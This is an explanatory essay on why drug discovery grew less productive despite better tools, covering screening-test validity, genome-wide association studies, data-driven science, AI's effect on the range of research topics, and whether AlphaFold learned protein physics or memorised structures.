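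GSK could have tested ten times as many compounds on its enzymes without learning which ones would enter a cell. A dependable theory of what lets a compound enter would have allowed chemists to fill the library with suitable ones, but nobody had such a theory.

However, there must have been other difficulties besides getting compounds into bacteria. Some of Pfizer's screens used whole bacteria, and a compound that kills a bacterium has usually got inside or damaged it from outside. Yet Pfizer's overall success rate was about the same as GSK's. One likely reason is that many substances that kill bacteria also poison people, for instance because they break up any membrane they touch. The libraries may have contained very few compounds that were potent, able to enter bacteria and safe.

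Much slower methods had once worked better. Lewis notes that nearly all the antibiotics in use in 2013 were compounds from the 1940s to the 1960s or their derivatives. Scientists had found most of these compounds by screening actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, for substances that killed other bacteria. Some of the substances were presumably good at entering bacterial cells because the microbes that made them had evolved to compete with other microbes. But this method also became impractical eventually, because scientists kept rediscovering the same compounds.

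### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley offer a general explanation of how research could become less productive while its tools improved so much. They start from the validity of the tests companies use to choose between compounds. They measure validity as the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters, such as success in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks compounds perfectly, and 0 means it is no better than choosing at random.

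A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops only the one with the best score. Write X for a compound's score and T for its true value, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X and T are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = r × X + √(1 − r²) × E

where E stands for everything that affects the compound's true value and that the test does not pick up. E is independent of X and averages zero, so choosing the highest X does nothing to improve E. The expected true value of the chosen compound is therefore r × M, where M is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

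M is about 3.24 for 1,000 compounds and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows slowly because very high values are so rare. The expected true value of the winner, in standard deviations above the average compound, comes out like this:

| Correlation r | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 3.47 |

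If a company tests 1,000 compounds at r = 0.5, the best one has an expected value of 1.62. If it switches to a cheaper test with r = 0.4 and uses the savings to screen 10,000, the expected value falls to 1.54. It would need to screen roughly 23,000 compounds to match the original 1.62. With a very poor test, even a huge search achieves little. At r = 0.1, the best of a million compounds has an expected value of about 0.49, slightly less than the best of four at r = 0.5. The same arithmetic applies whenever people use a proxy to pick the best of many candidates, including when they choose between AI models by their scores on a safety benchmark.

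Screening more compounds sometimes helps more than improving the test's validity. At r = 0.4, going from 100 compounds to 1,000 gains slightly more than raising r to 0.5 would. When the test is already good, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected value by an eighth, whereas going from 1,000 compounds to 10,000 increases it by nearly a fifth. So a company should buy more robots if its test is good, but first look for a better test if it is poor.

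Scannell and Bosley's model uses pass marks instead of picking a single winner, and calculates what share of the compounds that pass would succeed. In much of the range they examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing the number of compounds tenfold. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, or impossible to detect amid the experimental noise.

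Adding more tests is an imperfect remedy. In one of their examples, a compound passes if it is in the top tenth on every test, and counts as a success if it is in the top tenth on the real outcome. Finding one success takes 14 compounds with a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with the outcome, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. Two assays may agree because they share a mistake, and a second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the outcome.

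They suggest that validity fell because a test that predicts well leads to effective drugs, which leave less reason to study that disease. Researchers then move on to diseases for which the tests are poor, and keep using those tests because they have no others. In the most productive period of drug discovery, researchers tried relatively few compounds but often observed the effects directly in patients. These trials were often badly designed by modern standards, but an effect in one patient is a fairly good guide to the effect in another.

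This hypothesis is difficult to test because nobody can give thousands of untried compounds to people to find out how well an assay predicts the results. Researchers can make a rough estimate once a field has enough successful drugs, but by then they need it less. The model shows that a modest fall in validity could cancel out huge gains in speed, but not that it did. Scannell and Bosley think managers made things worse by focusing on what they could measure. The number of compounds screened in a month is easy to report, while the validity of a new assay is "an educated guess at best".

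### The case for screening

Defenders of screening think critics expected too much from one step in a long process. David Burns, who managed the screening group at Abbott Laboratories, told the trade journalist McGee that screening was useful but "not the panacea". Others argued that the investments of the previous decade and a half were only beginning to mature.

*High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* counts 58 drugs that regulators approved between 1991 and 2008 and whose starting compound was known. High-throughput screening supplied the starting compound for 19 of them, about a third. That probably understates its contribution, because many drugs approved early in the period must have begun development before companies had the technique. But the count leaves out what the screens cost and how many failed, so it can't show that screening was a good use of money.

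Researchers also disagree about whether choosing a target first is the best way to look for drugs. The alternative is phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful change in cells or animals without deciding in advance which molecule the drug should act on. *How were new medicines discovered?* counted the small-molecule drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 that worked in a new way. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of them and target-based work 17, even though the industry had concentrated on targets.

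*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and found that 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs came from target-based work. This favours the defenders, who had said the results needed time. But it doesn't simply reverse the earlier finding, because the 113 include drugs other than small molecules, such as antibodies, and target-based work doesn't have to involve a large screen.

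The best argument from defenders of high-throughput screening may be that a screen cannot correct a bad choice of target. If blocking an enzyme does not help patients, even a perfect screen will only find compounds that block it without helping them. The money lost in the clinical trial is then due to a mistake that biologists made before screening began. Stricter regulation and competition from older drugs would have raised costs in any case.

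Robots can also be useful when the biology is unclear, provided that the assay is close enough to the disease. Researchers at Bristol-Myers Squibb screened compounds for the ability to stop the hepatitis C virus from copying its genetic material inside human cells. *Chemical genetics strategy identifies an HCV NS5A inhibitor with a potent clinical effect* (Gao et al., 2010) describes the resulting drug, which acts on a viral protein called NS5A. This protein has no known enzyme activity, so nobody could have set up an ordinary enzyme assay for it. The screen showed that some compounds worked, but not how, so the researchers grew virus that resisted the compounds and traced the resistance to mutations in NS5A.

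## Finding patterns in large data sets

The hepatitis C screen found compounds that worked before anyone knew why. In his 2008 essay "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, argued that scientists could often stop there. He claimed that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", so correlations could replace causal explanations and science could advance without coherent models. Succi and Coveney quote the claim in *Big data* (2019) and call it an extreme stance.

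The computer scientist Jim Gray had made a more modest case the year before, in a talk to a board of the US National Research Council. He said science had described nature for a thousand years. For the last few hundred it had also built theories, and for a few decades it had simulated what was too complicated to solve on paper. Now, he said, scientists were exploring data that instruments or simulations had produced and software had processed, and they often looked at the data only late in their work. *The Fourth Paradigm* (Hey, Tansley and colleagues, 2009) collects essays on this idea.

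In the version of his talk printed in *The Fourth Paradigm*, Gray described data exploration as unifying theory, experiment and simulation, and he did not expect theory to end. He also thought some searches were much easier than others. Physicists looking for the Higgs particle had a good idea of what its decay would look like, so they could set many computers to check the records for it. Finding groups that nobody had described in advance was harder because the work typically grew with the cube of the number of records, so ten times the data required a thousand times the computing.

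### Genome-wide association studies

Genetics came closest to the kind of search Anderson had in mind. Geneticists used to pick a gene that seemed likely to affect a disease, then test whether patients had unusual versions of it. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants across the whole genome instead. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* (Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues, 2008) calls this an "unbiased review of the entire genome".

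A variant is a position where people's DNA differs, for example where some have the base T and others C. Everyone inherits two copies of most of their DNA, so a person can have zero, one or two Cs at that position. A study of body weight might go like this:

1. Researchers measure each participant's body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. A DNA chip or a sequencing machine reads the participant's variants.
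2. For each variant, a program fits the equation BMI = a + b × g + c + error, where g is the number of Cs and c stands for adjustments for things like age, sex and ancestry.
3. The program calculates a p-value, the probability of a slope b at least this far from zero if the variant had no relation to BMI.
4. The researchers keep the variants with p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

The adjustment for ancestry matters because a variant may be common in a population that also eats differently. Without the adjustment, the variant could appear to affect weight when the diet was responsible.

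The strict threshold limits false positives, which are also a problem for drug companies when they screen a million compounds. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, a million independent tests of variants with no effect would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study to about 5%.

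People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so testing two neighbours can be almost the same as testing one of them twice. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* (2007) uses an estimate that testing all the common variants in 500,000 bases amounts to 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion bases, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives a significance threshold of 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

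The study produces a list of regions. The variant with the smallest p-value in a region may have no effect itself and only lie near one that does. Researchers can narrow a region down by fine mapping. *Whole-Genome Sequencing Coupled to Imputation Discovers Genetic Signals for Anthropometric Traits* used a program that estimated each variant's probability of being the cause, assuming that each region contained only one causal variant. The program then produced sets of variants that should include the causal one 95% of the time.

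Even a set containing a single variant would not identify the gene. Most of the variants these studies find lie outside protein-coding DNA, and they may work by making some other gene more or less active. The set also doesn't show which tissue matters, or how a change in the gene's activity would alter the trait. In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) make the same criticism of purely data-driven biology in general, arguing that it gives no conceptual account of the processes it is applied to.

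### FTO and obesity

In 2007, a British-led team looking for the genetic causes of type 2 diabetes found that a cluster of variants in FTO, a gene whose function was then unknown, was associated with the disease. The association disappeared when the team took BMI into account, which suggested that the variants affected diabetes only through their effect on weight. Among about 39,000 people, adults with two copies of the risk version weighed about three kilograms more than those with none.

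The natural guess was that FTO itself controlled weight. Later that year, biochemists showed that the gene's protein removes small chemical tags from DNA. In 2009 another group reported that mice without the gene were lean, and in 2010 researchers found that mice with extra copies were fat.

But the human variants lie in an intron, a part of the gene that cells do not use to make the protein. In 2014 a team led from the University of Chicago used a method that detects which stretches of DNA touch when the molecule folds. The stretch containing the variants touched a different gene, IRX3, hundreds of thousands of bases away. In samples of human brain, the variants were associated with differences in the activity of IRX3 but not FTO. Mice without IRX3 were 25% to 30% lighter than normal.

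A year later, researchers in Boston and elsewhere proposed a mechanism. In cells that are developing into fat cells, a protein normally binds near one of the variants and limits the activity of the gene IRX3 and its neighbour IRX5. Changing a single base from T to C stops the protein binding. The two genes become more active, and the cells store more energy and burn less of it as heat. When the researchers edited the C back to a T in cells from people with the risk version, the cells regained their ability to produce heat.

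This proposal came eight years after the signal was found, and it may still be incomplete, since there is also evidence that the region affects appetite through the brain. A larger association study could have made the signal clearer, but it could not have revealed how the DNA folds. Somebody had to suspect that the variants might affect a different gene from the one containing them, and then find an experiment to test that.

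FTO also shows what a hypothesis-free search can do. Neither FTO nor IRX3 was a recognised candidate for common obesity, so a geneticist testing only plausible genes would probably have left both out. The later experiments were possible only because the scan had drawn attention to a region that nobody had a theory about.

### Is such a search free of theory?

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no search for patterns can be free of theory, where "theory" includes any concept or background knowledge of the thing under study. To generalise from several observations, someone has to treat them as instances of the same phenomenon, which requires already having a concept of it. Machine learning generalises from examples, so it needs concepts too, even if its users don't notice that they have supplied them.

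Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose, for example, that a program is given 20 cases, each labelled yes or no, and has to predict the label of a 21st. Of all the possible rules that fit the 20 cases, exactly half give a yes for the next one. If every rule is equally likely, the program can do no better than a coin toss, however cleverly it analyses the data. It can do better only by favouring some rules over others, and the data alone cannot justify that preference.

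The researchers in the BMI study chose a linear equation, which assumes that a second C adds as much weight as the first. This seems to be wrong for FTO. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects*, a study of 120,000 British people, found that FTO's effect on obesity is partly recessive, meaning that the second copy adds more. The threshold also rests on an assumption about the participants, because its figure of a million tests comes from European genomes. *Role of Sex on the Genetic Susceptibility to Childhood Asthma*, which studied Latino and African American children, recalculated the threshold for this reason. BMI is itself a proxy, since it counts muscle as well as fat.

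A worse problem arises when the data omit the variable that matters. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who found that mortality in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell steadily with height above the Thames. Farr took this as evidence that bad air collected in low places. The correlation was real, but low-lying districts were also closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta thinks an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit, but could not have arrived at the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nothing in the records corresponded to one.

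Djajadikerta credits the breakthrough on cholera to microscopes and culture dishes. But in 1854 the physician John Snow made a strong case that water spread the disease, without identifying any microbe. He identified the water company supplying each house where someone had died, and showed that deaths were far more common among customers of the company that drew from a dirtier part of the river. Counting deaths worked well once someone thought to record the water supply. So the example is better evidence that people need to choose the right variables than that statistics cannot find causes.

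Even with the right variables, people have to do a lot of work before a computer can search the data. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli, whose view Andrews summarises, holds that scientists' existing concepts and goals have already shaped any data they have. Much of Leonelli's research concerns the curators of biological databases, who decide how to label results so that biologists working on other species can find and use them.

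Gray, an enthusiast for data-driven science, made a similar observation as an engineer. One program can use another's results only if people have agreed on "a standard representation for what a gene is", or a galaxy, or a temperature measurement. He recommended starting the design of a scientific database with the 20 most important questions that scientists wanted it to answer. The labour is also expensive. He described telescopes that cost $15 million to $20 million and needed 20 to 50 people to operate them, but thousands to write the code that handled their data.

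Anderson's defenders could accept all this. When people call a genome-wide study hypothesis-free, they usually mean that nobody had to guess which genes affect the trait, and that is true. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "theory" means a hypothesis about the cause or the concepts that define the search. Researchers can often search without such a hypothesis, but not without the concepts. *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* takes a middle view, that research has always combined hypotheses with exploration of data.

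Andrews goes further and denies that induction can depend on theory to a greater or lesser degree, which seems too strong. The study of 120,000 people used one threshold for scanning about 15 million independent variants and a much easier one for 72 variants that earlier work had already connected to BMI. Prior knowledge reduced the evidence that a variant needed by an amount we can calculate. The last column below gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the same small effect, relative to a study that tests a single variant.

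| Variants tested | Threshold | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 1 |
| 72, from earlier studies | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 |
| About 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 |
| About 15 million | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.8 |

Searching a million genetic variants without a hypothesis takes only about five times as many participants as testing one good guess. The search is worthwhile if good guesses are rare, which helps to explain why geneticists adopted the method. But it depends on having a complete list of things to test. Geneticists have one because the genome is finite and machines can read it, whereas Farr had no list of everything that might cause cholera.

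### AI and the range of topics scientists study

If pattern-finding works best where people have already collected suitable data, scientists who use it may drift towards those subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looked for this drift in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, across biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

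The study used a language model trained to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. When checked against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It would have missed papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are older statistical tools, so "AI" here mostly means pattern-finding software rather than the agents that now attempt whole projects.

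Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Teams on papers that used AI were also smaller, with 31% fewer junior scientists but only 11% fewer established ones, as one would expect if software were doing the technical work that junior scientists mostly do.

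The career gaps between AI users and other scientists are probably much larger than the effect of AI. When Hao and colleagues traced careers, they counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user. If they used the same rule to compare output, prolific scientists would be more likely to count as AI users simply because they had published more papers. For example, if AI had no effect on anyone and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance.

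A fairer comparison in the same study matched scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations and published 10% more papers. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. It may, but the matched scientists could still have differed in ambition, funding or laboratory.

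To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, and found the centre of each group. A group's "knowledge extent" was the distance from its centre to its farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

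This measure of breadth is strange because it depends on a single outlying paper in each sample. AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly the papers spread out. But both results might partly reflect the wording of abstracts. The AI papers were selected because their titles and abstracts describe similar methods, so a model given the same text may place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

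*When AI Meets Science* (2026) measures concentration by the share of papers in each field's five most popular topics, without using the 768 dimensions. In most fields, that share was 20 percentage points higher among papers using AI than among other papers. This makes it more likely that AI papers really are concentrated, but it does not explain why.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the reason is data. Topics with more data had a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. However, they measured how much data a topic had by how often its papers used words such as "data" and "dataset", and papers that use AI might well use those words more often anyway.

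James Evans, a co-author, calls the narrowing "a kind of a public goods problem" in a report carried by WKMS (2026). Each scientist may do well by choosing a problem where the tools work, while the field neglects other problems. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that AI papers cover less ground than an equal number of other papers. Science as a whole narrows only if the AI papers replace more varied work. If they add to that work, the total range stays the same or grows.

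To find out which is happening, researchers would need to follow the same fields over time or, better, randomly choose which scientists get a tool first. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) made a comparison over time. In subfields that had already been using more AI, it found no clear change after 2022 in the breadth of the work that papers cited, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a slight increase or decrease.

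The effect may also depend on how capable the tools are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar subjects easier to work on, so scientists stay with them. Beyond some level of capability, it becomes worthwhile for them to move further from those subjects. The papers in the Nature study end in early 2025, so most of them would predate AI that capable, even if Gans is right about its effect.

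## Predicting protein structures

AI's best-known scientific success is in predicting the shapes of proteins, and few topics have better data. AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, predicts where almost every atom in a protein lies, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it. It relies on patterns in structures that experimenters spent half a century collecting.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. The antibiotic trimethoprim, for example, blocks a bacterial enzyme by fitting into a pocket on it. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the problem of predicting shapes to a 1961 experiment in which the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme and found that it refolded by itself. With some exceptions,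 then, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, so it should be possible to calculate the shape from the sequence. For decades, though, the only dependable way to learn a protein's shape was to measure it.

### Crystallography and the Protein Data Bank

Most of the measurements came from X-ray crystallography. A crystallographer purifies the protein, then tries many mixtures of salts and solvents until one makes it crystallise, which may never happen. X-rays passing through the crystal scatter into thousands of spots. From these the crystallographer calculates the density of electrons at each point x in the crystal:

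ρ(x) = (1/V) × Σ F(h) × cos(2π h·x − φ(h))

Each spot h contributes one wave to the sum, and V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The brightness of a spot gives the strength of its wave, F, but the detector can't record the wave's offset, φ, which is also needed to compute the map. Crystallographers either recover the offsets by adding heavy atoms to the crystal or start from those of a similar protein whose structure they already know. They then fit the protein chain into the map and adjust the chain until it accounts for the spots.

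Machines took over these jobs one at a time, and not in the order crystallographers do them. Computers did the calculations almost from the beginning. John Kendrew's group in Cambridge used one for the first protein structure, myoglobin, in 1958. Motorised instruments began to measure the spots in the 1960s, and electronic detectors later replaced film. Around 2000, robots started to set up thousands of crystallisation trials, and programs could trace the chain through a good map unaided. Growing the crystal still took trial and error. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that a single structure still took months to years of work.

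Crystallographers also agreed to pool their results, and in 1971 they founded the Protein Data Bank (PDB) at Brookhaven, the laboratory where Hough had built his film scanner. The PDB opened with seven structures. It stores the coordinates of each atom in a common format, and by the 1990s leading journals expected authors to deposit any structure they published. A US programme that began in 2000 chose proteins from families with no known structure, which made the archive more varied as well as larger.

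DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018, when the Protein Data Bank held about 140,000. Many of these were repeats or close variants, and Jumper and colleagues count around 100,000 unique proteins. The archive's American managers estimate that redoing a structure costs roughly $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the archive as it stood in 2018 would have cost about $14 billion.

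### A contest with hidden answers

An archive also makes it easy for researchers to fool themselves, because anyone can adjust a program until it reproduces structures already public. To prevent this, structural biologists have run a contest called CASP every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure hand over only the sequence. Competitors submit their predictions before the structure becomes public, and independent assessors compare the two. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, describe the contest as doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

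CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the real one, finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, scores improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins still could not be predicted accurately. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) reports that the average score for proteins without a useful relative in the archive rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, when competitors had begun to use deep learning. AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020.

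Jumper and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 with its rivals by the typical distance between predicted and true positions:

RMSD = √((1/n) × Σ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the error for amino acid i, and n is the number of amino acids left after dropping the worst 5%. AlphaFold 2's median error across 87 targets was 0.96 Å, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. On the contest's overall ranking, which adds up standardised scores, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 and David Baker's group came second with 92.1, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) reports.

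### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user supplies the protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. AlphaFold 2 then searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. Biologists could collect that many only because machines had made sequencing cheap.

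The alignment is useful because positions that mutate together tend to touch. In this invented example, each row shows the same two positions in a different organism's version of a protein:

| Organism | Position 12 | Position 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Positive | Negative |
| Chicken | Positive | Negative |
| Yeast | Negative | Positive |
| Bacterium | No charge | No charge |

If position 12 of a protein is positively charged and position 87 is negatively charged, their attraction can help hold the folded chain together. If a mutation made position 12 negative, the two positions would repel each other and the protein might stop working, unless position 87 also changed. Over millions of years, such paired changes leave a correlation between the two positions' columns in an alignment of related protein sequences, even when the positions are far apart along the chain.

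Correlations can mislead here too, because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may vary together without touching. By 2011 researchers had a statistical method for separating direct from indirect correlations. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* describes using it to compute reasonably accurate structures for 15 proteins, each in well under an hour on a laptop. So people had shown that this clue could yield a structure long before DeepMind used it.

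AlphaFold 2 stores its intermediate results in two tables. One holds the sequence alignment. The other, called the pair representation, has a row and a column for every amino acid, so the table for a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 cells. Each cell holds numbers describing how two amino acids relate in space. The network's 48 successive blocks pass information back and forth between the tables, so a correlation in the alignment can change an estimated distance, and that estimate can change how the network processes the alignment.

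The cells also have to be consistent with one another. For any three amino acids,

d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C)

so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. DeepMind's researchers arranged the calculations in triangles to take advantage of this. They put the geometry into the design, so the network did not have to work it out from the data.

The last part of the network turns the pair representation into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them step by step. Neighbours in the chain can move apart along the way, which lets the network adjust every part of the protein at once. It outputs coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process a few times.

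Each amino acid also gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it would match those in an experimental structure. Biologists usually take a score above 90 to mean very high accuracy and treat scores below 70 with caution. Across 10,795 protein chains released after the training cutoff, the correlation between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76.

DeepMind trained the network by comparing its predictions with structures from the PDB and adjusting it to reduce the errors. The researchers then used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. This method got more out of the PDB but still depended on it, because the network that made the predictions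 had been trained on PDB structures.

The finished program needs about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids. It becomes much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

### Does AlphaFold contain a theory of folding?

After the 2020 contest, CASP's organisers announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem, and some scientists objected to the word. In February 2022, Peter Moore and colleagues published a short article in *Science* with "Not yet solved" in its title. IUCr's *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* contrasts their view with that of researchers who had just urged structural biologists to move on to other problems.

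The disagreement is partly about which problem people mean. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* counts at least four: predicting the final structure, explaining how a loose chain becomes a folded one, understanding proteins that never fold, and understanding the misfolding involved in diseases such as Alzheimer's. It credits AlphaFold with solving only the first. *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, similarly distinguishes a protein's shape from the process that produces it, and attributes the success of prediction especially to patterns extracted from the PDB.

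Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold learned some of the physics anyway. Outeiral and colleagues looked for signs of it in the partial structures that eight prediction programs produced on the way to an answer. They used 170 proteins whose folding biochemists had studied in the laboratory, of which 90 fold in a single step and 80 pause at an intermediate stage. They then checked whether the programs' structures formed in one step or several.

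AlphaFold 2's partial structures gave the right answer about 61% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of protein. A simple formula that used only the length of the chain was right 66% of the time. None of the seven programs that the researchers ran themselves was significantly better than this formula. AlphaFold 2's partial structures were also only weakly related to how fast proteins fold. For seven of the nine proteins with data on their intermediate stage, the partial structures had very little in common with the experimental results.

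Outeiral and colleagues had only one AlphaFold 2 run for each protein, so their figures for that program are rough. A bigger limitation is that nobody designed these programs to simulate folding over time. A program could be very good at judging which shapes are stable and still reach the stable one by a route that no real protein takes. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat AlphaFold's intermediate steps as a record of how a protein folds, but it doesn't rule out that AlphaFold learned other physics.

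A protein tends to settle in the shape with the lowest free energy, so predicting its structure from physics requires a function that gives the energy of any shape and a way to search an astronomical number of shapes for the one with the lowest energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) suggest that AlphaFold 2 learned something like the energy function, and needs the alignment of related protein sequences mainly to find the right region to search.

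To test whether AlphaFold 2 could judge shapes without evolutionary clues, the researchers withheld the alignment. They gave the model a sequence and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong, and hid details that could have revealed the decoy's own sequence. If the model could judge shapes, its confidence should be higher for better decoys. The researchers combined its confidence scores with a measure of how closely its output matched the decoy, and used the result to rank thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins.

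AlphaFold 2's ranking of the decoys had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with their true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a widely used program with a hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold 2 also ranked decoys from the 2020 CASP contest better than the other entrants' methods did, so the result does not depend on proteins it had seen in training. Without an alignment or a decoy, it predicted the same proteins poorly, as one would expect if it could score shapes well but could not search for them.

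However, Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, to mean a function whose value is best near a protein's true structure and generally tracks how likely the protein is to take a given shape. A program might learn such a function from the shapes of real proteins, without representing the forces that produce those shapes.

Fold-switching proteins help to separate these possibilities because each has two very different stable shapes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 280,000 predictions for 92 of these proteins, made using several versions of AlphaFold and methods meant to vary its output. The predictions captured both shapes for only 32 of the proteins, though most of the structures were probably in the training data. For seven other proteins that were not in the training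 data, AlphaFold predicted the alternative shape of one.

Chakravarty and colleagues also used a version of the decoy test to check whether AlphaFold 2 could identify which of a protein's two shapes has the lower energy. It was right half the time, no better than chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that it learned the real energy function. It can identify a badly wrong structure, but both shapes in this test were real.

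The clearest sign of memorisation came from RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end forms helices while attached to the rest of the protein, but folds into flat sheets when separated. The researchers gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, with no alignment, and all 25 predictions had the helices seen in the whole protein. A follow-up by Schafer and Porter (2024), *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested a similar network trained on fewer structures, again to measure how much success with fold-switching proteins depends on having seen both shapes.

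Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that were released after its training cutoff and had no close relative in the training data. Fold-switching proteins are also unusual, and Chakravarty and colleagues mention a newer method that found one of the shapes their own attempts had missed.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran a blunter test on newer programs, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ATP in place. Another used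 bulky phenylalanine, which should have filled the pocket where the ATP binds. A third replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

With the glycine version, all four programs left the ATP where it had been. With the other two versions, some programs moved it slightly, but several still put it in the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, the small molecule stayed in the same position.

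Only some of these predictions were physically impossible. When the researchers simulated the ATP enzyme's physics, the ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time before any changes and 42% of the time with glycine, so it was reasonable to predict that the ATP would stay there with glycine. With phenylalanine or the dissimilar amino acids, it was never in the pocket. The researchers think the mistakes occur because changing a few amino acids hardly affects which related sequences the database search finds, so the program receives almost the same evidence as before. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports that predictions of proteins' own structures are similarly insensitive to changes in sequence.

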